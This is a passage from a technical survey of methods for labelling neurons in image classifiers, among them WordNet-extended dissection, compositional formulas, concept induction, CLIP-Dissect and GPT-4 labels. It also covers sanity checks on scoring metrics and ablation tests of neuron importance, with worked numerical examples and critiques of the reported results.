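In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu (2022) use WordNet to create masks for broader categories. They link Broden's object labels to WordNet entries and follow the "is a" links upwards. A cat is a feline, a feline is a carnivore and a carnivore is an animal, so every pixel labelled "cat" also counts as "animal". The mask for a higher category is the union of the masks below it. This raises the number of concepts from 672 to 1,177 without anyone having to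 outline new regions in the images.

Suppose cats and dogs cover 300 pixels each. A neuron is active on 90 cat pixels, 90 dog pixels and 20 others. Its IoU is 90/410 ≈ 0.22 with "cat" and the same with "dog", but 180/620 ≈ 0.29 with their union, so the neuron matches the higher category better than either animal. In AlexNet, more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU threshold were higher categories, although these make up only 43 percent of the concepts (505 of 1,177).

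The new masks can be tied, just as columns of a class-attribute table can. For example, "cat" and "feline" are tied if cats are the only felines in the dataset. The extension uses only "is a" links, so it adds only categories. It can produce a mask for "animal" but not for "striped".

Massidda and Bacciu use two main measures, the IoU, with the same formula as in Network Dissection, and one that corresponds to recall:

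recall = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|L|

They prefer recall for neurons that respond to several things, because activity on a car would lower such a neuron's IoU with "cat" but not its recall. The two measures can give very different labels, as they do for one neuron in a ResNet-18:

| Highest IoU | Score | Highest recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
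| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

With an IoU threshold of 0.02, this neuron matches at least five concepts. At 0.03 it matches three, at 0.04 it matches only "house", and at 0.1 it has no label. Massidda and Bacciu found that, in general, the number of matched concepts falls rapidly as the threshold rises.

Recall favours specialised concepts for two reasons. First, if the masks of the concepts below a category don't overlap, the category's recall is a weighted average of those concepts' recalls, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Second, the neuron is active on only 0.5 percent of positions, so recall can exceed 0.2 only for concepts that cover less than 2.5 percent of the pixels. A neuron with high recall for "bandstand" responds reliably to bandstands, but they may be a tiny part of what it responds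 to.

### Groups of related neurons

Massidda and Bacciu also use WordNet to group neurons into what they call circuits, which are sets of linked matches. They link two matches if one neuron is in an earlier layer than the other and their concepts are similar enough. They measure similarity by combining positions in WordNet with word frequencies in text. A low similarity threshold joins all the matches into one circuit, while a high one leaves few links.

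One circuit in AlexNet contains 27 neurons that match six concepts: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey. Massidda and Bacciu set all 27 to zero and measured the change in top-5 accuracy, which is the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses. As a comparison, they set only the neurons for "jersey" to zero, since that was the circuit's most common concept. These are the five largest drops in each case:

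| Whole circuit | Drop | "Jersey" neurons only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing store | 0.08 | clothing store | 0.05 |
| gift shop | 0.06 | gift shop | 0.05 |
| dressing room | 0.05 | fabric store | 0.04 |
| fabric store | 0.03 | hardware store | 0.03 |
| closet | 0.03 | castle | 0.02 |

Four of the five classes in the first list are obviously connected with clothes. This is good evidence that the group contributes to recognising those classes, which an IoU can't show. However, the comparison isn't much help in judging the size of the drops, because removing part of a circuit should do less damage than removing all of it. Removing 27 random neurons from the same layers would be a better control. The smaller drops may also be noise, since a drop of 0.03 is only three of the 100 test photographs per class, and the table lists the largest drops among 365 classes.

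In a second experiment, Massidda and Bacciu trained weighted combinations of neurons to detect each concept, then tested whether a combination in one layer influences a related one in the next. They measured how often a small increase in the first would raise the second on regions that show the second concept, and subtracted 0.5 so that zero means no consistent influence. Within a circuit of animal concepts in ResNet-18, the published values range from 0.06 to 0.37. When they assigned the concepts at random, the average was zero. This control is stronger than the one for clothing, and it suggests that similarity between concepts in WordNet corresponds to a connection in the network.

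### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Instead of looking for a higher category in a knowledge graph, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* builds new concepts from existing ones. Mu and Andreas, who used the results for their copy-paste images, searched for the logical formula whose mask best fits a neuron. For a neuron in ResNet-18 that responds to water, the search went as follows:

| Formula | IoU |
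|---|---|
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

Another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the last formula, so the exact gain is uncertain for this neuron.

Testing every formula would take too long. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (AND, OR, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of length three. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They keep the ten best single concepts, combine each with every other concept, keep the ten best results and repeat. Each step tests about 33,000 formulas.

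The average IoU of the layer's 512 neurons rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68 percent. Some gain is inevitable, because allowing longer formulas adds candidates to the search without removing the shorter ones. A formula with ten concepts can also fit accidental features of the images. Running the same search on random mixtures of neurons, or scoring the formulas on new images, would show how much of the gain comes from these two effects.

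The formulas are often convincing. Single-concept matching labels one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, while a formula of length ten lists many kinds of sports field, excludes football fields and scores 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 88 of them (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination. In 28 of these, the words had no obvious connection but the images did. One such neuron has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas interpret it as a detector of vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the formula can only list things that have them, and a person has to supply the attribute, as with class-name tags.

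Mu and Andreas, like Bau and colleagues, look only at the top 0.5 percent of a neuron's activations. Later work has changed both the search and the activations it covers. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes a separate IoU for each range of activation values. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, describes a neuron that recognises windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a label from the top range alone would miss at least some of these.

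The 2023 paper also speeds up the search by using the sizes and extents of the regions to calculate an upper limit on each formula's IoU, and skipping the formula if this limit is too low. The search is still certain to find the best formula within the beam, but the beam can exclude better ones. For example, if neither "chequered" nor "floor" is among the ten best single concepts, the search never tries "chequered AND floor". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes how to find the best formula with certainty. It also describes a faster beam search, which sorts the candidates by estimated IoU and stops once the estimates fall below the IoU of the worst formula it would keep.

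### Core concepts from ConceptNet

In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) use ConceptNet to decide which concepts matter for a scene. They define a broad and a narrow set of these core concepts. The broad set contains every concept that the dataset labels in a scene and ConceptNet relates to that scene, such as bed, cabinet, lamp and floor for a bedroom. The narrow set keeps concepts that distinguish one scene from the others, such as bed and nightstand. Most of the experiments use a ResNet-18 and ADE20k, a set of 22,210 scene photographs with outlined regions.

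Guan and colleagues first use core concepts to explain the network's mistakes. If the network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room, the concepts that its neurons detect in the photograph should include more of the utility room's core concepts than of the bedroom's. This was true for 78.5 percent of mistakes with the broad version, compared with 43 percent when they used each scene's ten top concepts. With the narrow version it was true for 51.4 percent, which is about the level of chance.

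The 78.5 percent may partly reflect the number of core concepts per scene. If N is the set of detected concepts and C the set of core concepts, two of the measures are

coverage = |N ∩ C| / |C|  and  difference = |N \ C| / |C|

which add up to |N| / |C|. By the formulas as printed, the predicted scene had the higher coverage in 78.5 percent of mistakes and the higher difference in 87.3 percent. Both must therefore be higher in at least 65.8 percent, which is possible only if the predicted scene has fewer core concepts than the correct one. Comparing scenes with equally many core concepts would remove this effect.

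The paper's two main results concern other parts of the method. In Concept Filtering, Guan and colleagues merge concepts that are close together in ConceptNet, such as "armchair" and "chair", before matching them to neurons. In Model Manipulation, they use core concepts to change the network or its predictions.

| Reported gain | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| over 23 "points" | relative rise in IoU after merging concepts | the same network with unmerged concepts |
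| over 26% | relative rise in ADE20k accuracy, from 52.96% to 67.11%, with a separate classifier | ResNet-18's own predictions |
| 3.27% | rise in performance after retraining with an extra penalty for missing core concepts | ordinary ResNet-18 |
| about 1.3% | rise in performance after disabling neurons that detect mostly non-core concepts | ResNet-18 with all neurons active |

The gain of over 23 percent is relative to the original IoU, so an average IoU of 0.06 would rise to about 0.074. Guan and colleagues tested four measures of closeness in ConceptNet, each with nine different numbers of clusters. The gains ranged from 17 to 26.3 percent, and each measure exceeded 23 percent at its best setting. Comparing these gains with those from merging concepts at random into the same number of clusters would show how much of the improvement comes from ConceptNet.

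The accuracy gain of over 26 percent amounts to 14.15 percentage points. It comes from a support vector machine, a simple type of classifier, which receives the network's hidden activations together with scores for how well the detected concepts fit each scene. The plain ResNet-18 is a weak baseline for this. A support vector machine given only the hidden activations would show what the concept scores add. A more serious problem is that the scores depend on hand-drawn outlines, which an ordinary new photograph doesn't have. Guan and colleagues count a neuron as detecting a concept in a photograph if its active area overlaps with the region outlined for that concept, so the scores contain information from the outlines, for instance that the photograph includes a bed. On OpenSurfaces, whose labels mostly name materials, accuracy rose only from 29.26 to 32.27 percent, which would make sense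 if much of the gain on ADE20k came from the names of labelled objects.

The results from disabling neurons and retraining are much smaller, but more informative about the network. Disabling neurons that detect mostly core concepts also lowered performance, as expected if the labels were right.

### The cost of drawing regions

Region labels test where a neuron responds much better than a class-attribute table does, but they require far more work and limit the search to concepts that someone has outlined in the images. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the method is also mainly suited to convolutional neurons, whether the labels are single concepts or logical combinations. A unit in a fully connected layer has no activation map to compare with a mask.

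Even in a convolutional layer, the location of a neuron's activation only approximately shows which part of the image caused it. Each position in a late layer takes input from a wide patch of the image, so a neuron that is active on a zebra may depend on the grass around it. Changing the background but not the zebra would test this.

The masks can come from a program instead of a person. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses a segmentation network, which assigns labels to pixels, to detect 335 kinds of objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Researchers can then use photographs that nobody has outlined, but the segmentation network's average IoU was 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. A neuron that does match a concept can therefore get a low score because the mask is wrong. Segmentation programs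 have since improved a great deal. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends logical labels to an open vocabulary, which has no fixed list of concepts, and reports tests on a scene classifier with two labelled collections, Pascal-Context and COCO-Stuff.

For attributes such as "striped", a knowledge graph could reduce the labelling work in exchange for less precise masks. If the graph contains the triple (zebra, HasProperty, striped) and people or a program have outlined the zebras, a researcher can treat every zebra region as striped instead of outlining the stripes, and do the same for tigers and bees. The resulting mask would include muzzles and hooves, but the researcher could still use it to rule out a neuron that responds to dry grass.

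## Checking a label on images that were not used to find it

A label may fit the images used to find it partly by accident, so a researcher can treat it as a hypothesis. If the label is "striped", for example, new pictures of striped things should activate the neuron, and most other new pictures should not. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues built a labelling procedure around such predictions in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026). The procedure continues work the group began in 2023 and finds labels by logical reasoning over a large hierarchy of classes.

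### Finding a label by concept induction

The classifier is a ResNet50V2 that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen, highway and skyscraper. Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K, and it classified 86 percent of the validation photographs correctly. They then labelled the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near the output.

To find a neuron's label, the researchers ran 1,370 ADE20K photographs through the network and noted the neuron's highest activation. Photographs that produced at least 80 percent of this value became positive examples, and those that produced 20 percent or less became negative examples. If the highest activation is 5, a photograph that produces 4.2 is a positive example, one that produces 0.6 is a negative example, and one that produces 2.5 is neither.

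A program called ECII then searches for a class that fits the positive examples but not the negative ones, a task known as concept induction. The classes come from a Wikipedia-derived hierarchy of about 2 million. ADE20K lists the objects in each photograph, and ECII links each object's name to the class with exactly the same name. If the hierarchy places sofas under furniture, a photograph with a sofa also counts as containing furniture, so ECII can propose either label. It can also join two classes, as in "shower stall and cistern". ECII uses only the lists of objects, not their outlines.

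ECII ranks the candidates by coverage:

coverage = (positive examples in the class + negative examples outside it) / all examples

The best labels had coverages between 0.961 and 1.000, but a label can have coverage that high without describing what activates the neuron. If a neuron has 10 positive and 990 negative examples, a class that fits none of the 1,000 photographs has a coverage of 990/1,000 = 0.99. For neuron 60, the label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of 87 new images of paper towels and jars activated the neuron.

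### New images from a web search

Dalal and colleagues collected the new images by searching Google Images for each label and downloading the top results. The results for a neuron's own label are its target images, and the results for all other labels are its non-target images. They used 80 percent of the images to confirm or reject labels and kept the rest for a statistical test.

A label counts as confirmed if at least 80 percent of its target images activate the neuron, regardless of how many non-target images also activate it. "Activate" seems to mean any activation above zero. Some table captions define it more strictly, as 80 percent of the neuron's maximum, but the error-margin table lists the same rates under "above zero".

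Fourteen of the 64 neurons were never active, and 20 of the other 50 had a confirmed label. Dalal and colleagues tested these 20 on the remaining images with the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every target image with every non-target image. Suppose a neuron's activations are 5, 4 and 1 on the target images and 2 and 0 on the non-target images. The target image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs. If the label were unrelated to the neuron, this would happen in about half the pairs. The test calculates how likely a result at least this far from half would be by chance.

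Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at p < 0.05, and 17 of them had p-values below 0.00001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the results. Two neurons share the label "skyscraper", which leaves 18 different labels. These are the results for seven of the neurons:

| Neuron | Label | Target images that activate it | Other images that activate it | Median activation (target / other) | p |
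|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 81% | 15% | 2.12 / 0 | < 0.00001 |
| 1 | crosswalk | 91% | 29% | 4.13 / 0 | < 0.00001 |
| 22 | skyscraper | 97% | 56% | 4.42 / 0.33 | < 0.00001 |
| 48 | road | 100% | 74% | 6.65 / 2.30 | < 0.00001 |
| 43 | central reservation | 98% | 85% | 8.08 / 3.60 | < 0.00001 |
| 18 | slope | 91% | 69% | 1.44 / 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0 | building | 81% | 73% | 2.00 / 1.50 | 0.10 |

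A label can pass the test and still describe the neuron badly. Neuron 43 responds more strongly to images of central reservations than to other images, but it is also active on 85 percent of those other images. Even the crosswalk neuron has low precision. It was active on 43 of 47 crosswalk images and on about 193 of some 666 others, so only 18 percent of its firings were on images found under "crosswalk". The true figure may be higher, because some images found under "road" probably also show crosswalks.

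Most of the crosswalk images that did not activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. Some of the other images that activated it showed roads, and several showed bushes or other plants. ECII's third-ranked label for this neuron was "bushes, bush", and 48 percent of the images found under that label activated it.

### Labels that name objects instead of attributes

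Nearly all of the 20 confirmed labels name objects or parts of objects, and none names a colour, a pattern or a shape. This reflects the method more than the network. ADE20K's lists contain objects, so ECII can only propose classes of objects. Dalal and colleagues also chose a late layer, because the colours and textures typical of earlier layers match their hierarchy less well.

As a result, a neuron that responds to an attribute is named after something that has it. Neuron 1 might respond to parallel white stripes, which crosswalks have. Network Dissection likewise chose "crosswalk" for a neuron that people described as detecting horizontal lines. Images of piano keys, striped awnings and roads without crossings would help decide between the two labels. Similarly, images of mountains activate neuron 43 even more often than images of central reservations do (99 against 96 percent). It may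 respond to something that mountains and highways share, such as open sky, which a list of objects on a road doesn't have a good name for.

Concept induction could produce attribute labels if a researcher added attributes to the hierarchy. Everything that ConceptNet describes as striped would become a subclass of "striped thing", so a photograph annotated with "zebra" would count as containing a striped thing. The gaps and ties of a class-attribute table would affect concept induction too, but testing the labels on new images could correct some of the errors. An image search for "striped" returns shirts and wallpaper as well as animals, so a neuron that responds only to striped animals would probably fail the 80 percent rule.

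Colours need more care, because a web search for "red" might return mostly roses and sports cars. It is better to collect images of the same kind of object in several colours, such as red, blue and white cars, and check whether the neuron's activation depends on the colour.

### Error margins and the user study

The rule for confirming labels does not account for false alarms, so Dalal and colleagues also calculate an error margin for each label. The error margin is the share of non-target images that activate the neuron above a certain level. This analysis first appeared in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024). They calculate the margin at 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent of the neuron's highest recorded activation. For the crosswalk neuron, it falls from 28 percent at the lowest level to 0.5 percent at the highest.

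The researchers wanted to test whether the margins from Google Images also hold for other photographs, but ADE20K's existing annotations were not complete enough. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark which of 33 concepts applied to each of 1,050 ADE20K photographs. Five people worked on each batch of 30 photographs. The table gives the margins for five concepts, some of which require several neurons to be active together.

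| Concept (neurons) | Google, above 20% | ADE20K, above 20% | Google, above 60% | ADE20K, above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| central reservation (43) | 58.0% | 34.3% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| building (0, 63) | 12.3% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| buffet (62) | 12.4% | 25.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| crosswalk (1) | 6.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| skyscraper (22, 26, 54, 63) | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

Dalal and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the margins generalise well. At the two lower levels, the rate on ADE20K stayed within the Google margin for 28 of the 33 concepts. This fell to 18 concepts at 40 percent and 15 at 60 percent, although most of the excesses at 60 percent were under one percentage point. Their test for all levels together gives a very low p-value, but it includes only the concepts that had already shown a significant difference between the two sets of images.

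The paper also interprets the error margins too favourably. For "buffet", it states that if neuron 62 exceeds 20 percent of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4 percent of cases. But 12.4 percent is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron above this level, and the share of detections that are wrong can be much larger. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet, and the neuron exceeds the level on eight of them. It also exceeds it on 12.4 percent of the other 990, or about 123. Then 123 of the 131 detections, or 94 percent, are wrong. An error margin is therefore of little use for judging how far to trust a detection unless one also knows how common the concept is.

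Requiring several neurons to be active together reduces false alarms. At the 20 percent level, neuron 22 is active on 21.9 percent of the images found under labels other than "skyscraper", while all four skyscraper neurons are active together on 0.9 percent. However, the share of skyscraper images that activate every required neuron above zero also falls, from 99 to 81 percent.

### Labels from CLIP-Dissect

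Concept induction needs someone to list the objects in each photograph. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, uses a vision-language model called CLIP instead. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to represent images and texts as lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description get similar numbers. It can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image.

CLIP-Dissect takes a set of images and a set of words, and looks for the word that fits the images a neuron is most active on. A simple average would favour words that fit almost every image, so the method uses a score called weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI). In the form that Oikarinen and colleagues give, it is

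WPMI = Σ (log c − λ log m)

The sum runs over the images that strongly activate the neuron. Here c is the estimated probability that the word applies to a given image, m is the word's average probability over all images, and λ sets the penalty for common words.

Suppose a neuron is strongly active on two photographs of bedrooms. The word "indoor" has a probability of 0.9 for both photographs and an average probability of 0.6, while "bed" has 0.8 for both and an average of 0.1. Without a penalty (λ = 0), "indoor" scores higher, at −0.21 against −0.45 for "bed". With λ = 1, "bed" scores higher, at 4.16 against 0.81.

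The vocabulary is easier to adapt to attributes than ADE20K's lists of objects. A researcher can replace the usual 20,000 common English words with a few hundred colours, patterns, materials and parts from a knowledge graph. But CLIP can still confuse an attribute with the things that have it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, list this among the method's limitations and give the example of answering "zebra" for a stripe. Removing class names from the vocabulary would prevent that answer, but the neuron might then get the label "striped" because CLIP associates the word with zebras. In either case, the researcher needs new images of striped objects to check the label.

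### Concept induction, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 compared

Dalal and colleagues tested CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4, a large language model, on the same 64 neurons. They gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive examples and in a smaller selection of negative ones. They asked it for the three types of object or scene that best described what only the positive examples had, and used one of the three answers.

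| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | about 2 million classes | 20,000 common words | any words |
| Needs lists of objects | yes | no | yes |
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons that passed the statistical test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among these | 18 | 5 | 14 |

Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the best of the three methods, mainly because it yields the most distinct labels. They count only 12 for GPT-4, apparently because they subtract two labels that failed on some neurons. Both labels passed on other neurons, which would make the count 14, though some of these are near-duplicates, such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene". GPT-4 nevertheless found passing labels for more neurons than concept induction did.

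The table compares single neurons to show how the labels differ. In each cell, the first percentage is the share of target images that activate the neuron, and the second is the share of other images that activate it. Both percentages come from the confirmation step.

| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk, 89% / 29% | restaurants, 32% / 34% | street scene, 92% / 30% |
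| 3 | night table, 90% / 57% | dresser, 95% / 66% | bedroom, 98% / 63% |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table, 89% / 16% | bedroom, 65% / 34% | living room, 95% / 42% |
| 43 | central reservation, 96% / 85% | highways, 100% / 62% | outdoor urban scene, 91% / 58% |
| 49 | footboard, chain, 89% / 67% | bedroom, 96% / 56% | bedroom, 96% / 36% |

The second percentages are only roughly comparable between methods, because which images count as "other" depends on the labels each method produced. Even so, "bedroom" seems a better description of neuron 49 than "footboard, chain". For neuron 41, "open fireplace, coffee table" is more selective than "living room".

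Most of GPT-4's labels name scenes, and many nearly repeat the classes the network learned to recognise. Such labels are plausible for neurons so close to the output, but they are little help in identifying the visual properties these neurons respond to. Concept induction is the more useful starting point for finding attributes because its labels are more specific and a person can trace each one to the objects that led to it, although the labels can be too specific.

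CLIP-Dissect did surprisingly poorly. For 31 of the 48 neurons it labelled, the target images activated the neuron less often than the other images did, compared with 11 of 50 for concept induction and four of 50 for GPT-4. Random labels would be expected to do about as well as CLIP-Dissect's, so the method may have been set up incorrectly for this network, for example with labels matched to the wrong neurons. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about CLIP-Dissect in general. Running the method on the output neurons, whose correct labels are known, would have revealed such a mistake.

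In a separate study, participants saw two groups of photographs and chose which of two lists of concepts better described the difference between them. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's in 63 percent of the comparisons, and lists written by people to GPT-4's in 69 percent. The lists described photographs, so the result reflects how sensible the labels sound, not whether they fit a neuron. GPT-4 worked only from object names. Current models can look at the photographs themselves, so they could propose colours and patterns that ADE20K's lists leave out.

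### How the same neuron can score 0.92 or 0.18

Whether a label passes depends on the score used to check it, whichever method proposed the label. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new images show stripes, and a neuron fires on 18 of those 20 but also on 82 images without stripes.

| | Striped | Not striped |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 18 | 82 |
| Neuron does not fire | 2 | 898 |

| Score | Calculation | Result |
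|---|---|---|
| recall | 18 / 20 | 0.90 |
| accuracy | (18 + 898) / 1,000 | 0.92 |
| precision | 18 / 100 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 18 / (18 + 82 + 2) | 0.18 |
| F1 | 2 × 18 / (100 + 20) | 0.30 |

A paper that reported only recall and accuracy could present this neuron as an excellent stripe detector, even though 82 of its 100 firings are on images without stripes. The accuracy is high because most images have no stripes and don't activate the neuron. A neuron that never fired would have an even higher accuracy of 980/1,000 = 0.98. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.30 for this neuron, while IoU is 0.18, but the two measures always rank labels in the same order because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

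The label still has some value despite its low precision, because stripes appear in 18 percent of the images that activate the neuron but in only 2 percent of all images.

### Sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores by spoiling correct labels. In the missing labels test, they took a concept that fits a neuron and randomly deleted about half of its marks, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added marks to random images until the concept had about twice as many, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests.

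The effect is clearest for a perfect neuron, which fires on all 20 striped images in a set of 1,000 and on no others. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random image with the attribute activates the neuron more than a random image without it, counting ties as half.

| Score | Correct marks (20) | Half deleted (10) | Doubled (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
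| accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Precision cannot detect the extra marks, and recall cannot detect the missing ones. Accuracy hardly changes in either test, and it changes even less for rarer attributes. If one image in 1,000 is striped, deleting half the marks lowers accuracy by 0.0005.

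Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on simulated perfect neurons and on real ones in eight settings, covering image and language models. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of the neurons in every test. The percentages below are the shares of real neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001.

| Score | Missing labels test | Extra labels test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
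| correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | pass |
| precision | 99% | 0% | fail |
| recall | 46% | 100% | fail |
| AUC, as defined above | 53% | 100% | fail |
| difference between mean activations (MAD) | 60% | 99% | fail |
| accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | fail |
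| WPMI | 96% | 59% | inconclusive |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every cut-off. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and it equals the correlation if you first subtract each list's mean. Oikarinen and colleagues are wary of cosine similarity despite its good scores because, without that step, adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the result. WPMI passed with some settings and failed with others.

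Passing is a minimum requirement. In the comparison on neurons with known labels, correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and MAD (0.70). Spearman correlation reached only 0.09. It uses ranks, which for a rare attribute depend mostly on how the many irrelevant images happen to be ordered.

Researchers often check a label by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so it misses labels that are too broad. Adding an equal number of random images, as some studies of language models do, isn't enough to correct this. Even correlation failed the extra labels test on such a sample, because highly activating images were still heavily overrepresented.

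The concept-induction study has the opposite weakness. Its rule that 80 percent of target images must activate the neuron measures recall, and its Mann–Whitney test uses the same pairwise comparison as AUC. A label that is much too narrow can pass both, which would explain how "central reservation" passed for a neuron that is also active on most other images. The problem is visible in the error margins, but Dalal and colleagues do not use them to reject labels. IoU or correlation would have been a stricter test of each label, provided someone had checked every image for the concept.

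### Generated images and repeated searches

An image generator can replace the web search. *LINE* (2026), which proposes a labelling method based on language models, describes how CoSy, a 2024 benchmark, does this. CoSy generates images from the label, runs them and a control set of natural photographs through the network, and compares the neuron's activations on the two sets using AUC and MAD.

Generated images are particularly useful for testing attribute labels, because a generator can separate things that usually occur together. It can draw a striped car, a zebra without stripes or dry grass without animals. The researcher still has to check the pictures, since a generator may add stripes to a zebra that should have none.

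Both of CoSy's scores, AUC and MAD, fail the missing labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that such scores suit generated images because the control photographs count as negatives even if some of them show the concept, which leaves the marks incomplete. AUC and MAD change little when marks are missing, but for the same reason they change little when a label is too narrow. A neuron that responds to all stripes could score almost as well with "zebra stripes" as with "stripes". One remedy is to use another model to estimate whether the concept is present in each image, including the controls, and then calculate a score that passes both tests.

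*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) includes checking in its labelling method. It reports better results than Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and four other methods on a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For output neurons, it compares the wording of each label with the class name. Hidden neurons have no class name, so it uses a mean activation rate for them. If this is the share of a label's images that activate the neuron, it ignores false alarms, as recall does, and a high rate would need a separate check for them.

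*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models write better labels when the prompt includes contrasting examples, which are images that do not activate the neuron. Concept induction uses negative examples in a similar way. The experiments cover ResNets trained on everyday photographs and a medical case study on skin lesions, and the results are measured on separate test images. The choice of contrast matters a great deal for attributes. If a neuron is active on zebras, a contrast with cars leaves "striped", "four-legged" and "animal" equally plausible, whereas a contrast with plain horses leaves mainly "striped".

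A score that passes the sanity checks can still vary with the choice of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives limits on how far scores such as accuracy, AUC and IoU can differ between the images used and the wider population they come from. These limits apply to poor scores as well as good ones, so the sanity checks are still needed. The paper also measures stability by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the same images, with repeats allowed, and searching for the label again each time.

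Suppose searches on 100 bootstrap samples label a neuron "striped" 70 times, "partly black" 26 times and "furry" four times. Reporting only "striped" would hide that 30 searches gave a different label. A researcher could instead report "striped or partly black", which covers 96 of the 100 searches, and collect images of crows and candy canes to decide between the two labels. Bootstrapping cannot replace these new images because it only reuses the original ones.

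## Testing whether the network uses the attribute

A neuron that responds reliably to red things may have no influence on what the network predicts. Its weights for the competing classes may be equal, as in the zebra and horse example, or it may be redundant because later layers can get the same information from another neuron. For example, a later layer can compute the larger of two activations, a and b, as a + max(0, b − a). If two neurons for red both have an activation of 3, the result is 3, and it stays at 3 if a researcher sets either one to zero.

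A neuron may contribute to a score without changing the answer. If "fire engine" leads "school bus" by 5 points and the "red" neuron supplies 2 of them, the network still answers "fire engine" without it. A test that counts only correct answers would miss this contribution.

Researchers have tested the influence of neurons mainly by removing them and seeing which predictions get worse, or by using a match between neurons and attributes to build classifiers for new classes.

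### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They studied a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

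selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. The index is 1 if only one class activates the neuron and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

They then set each neuron to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. For the digits, selectivity hardly predicted this increase, with a rank correlation of 0.095. For CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons increased the error less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons also did not increase the error more than removing others did. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons may even harm performance, and that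 studying networks through such neurons may be misleading.

The value that replaces the activation also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their mean activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero. A likely reason is that many neurons are inactive on most images. Zero is then a normal value for them, while fixing them at the mean gives later layers a weak signal of the feature in every image.

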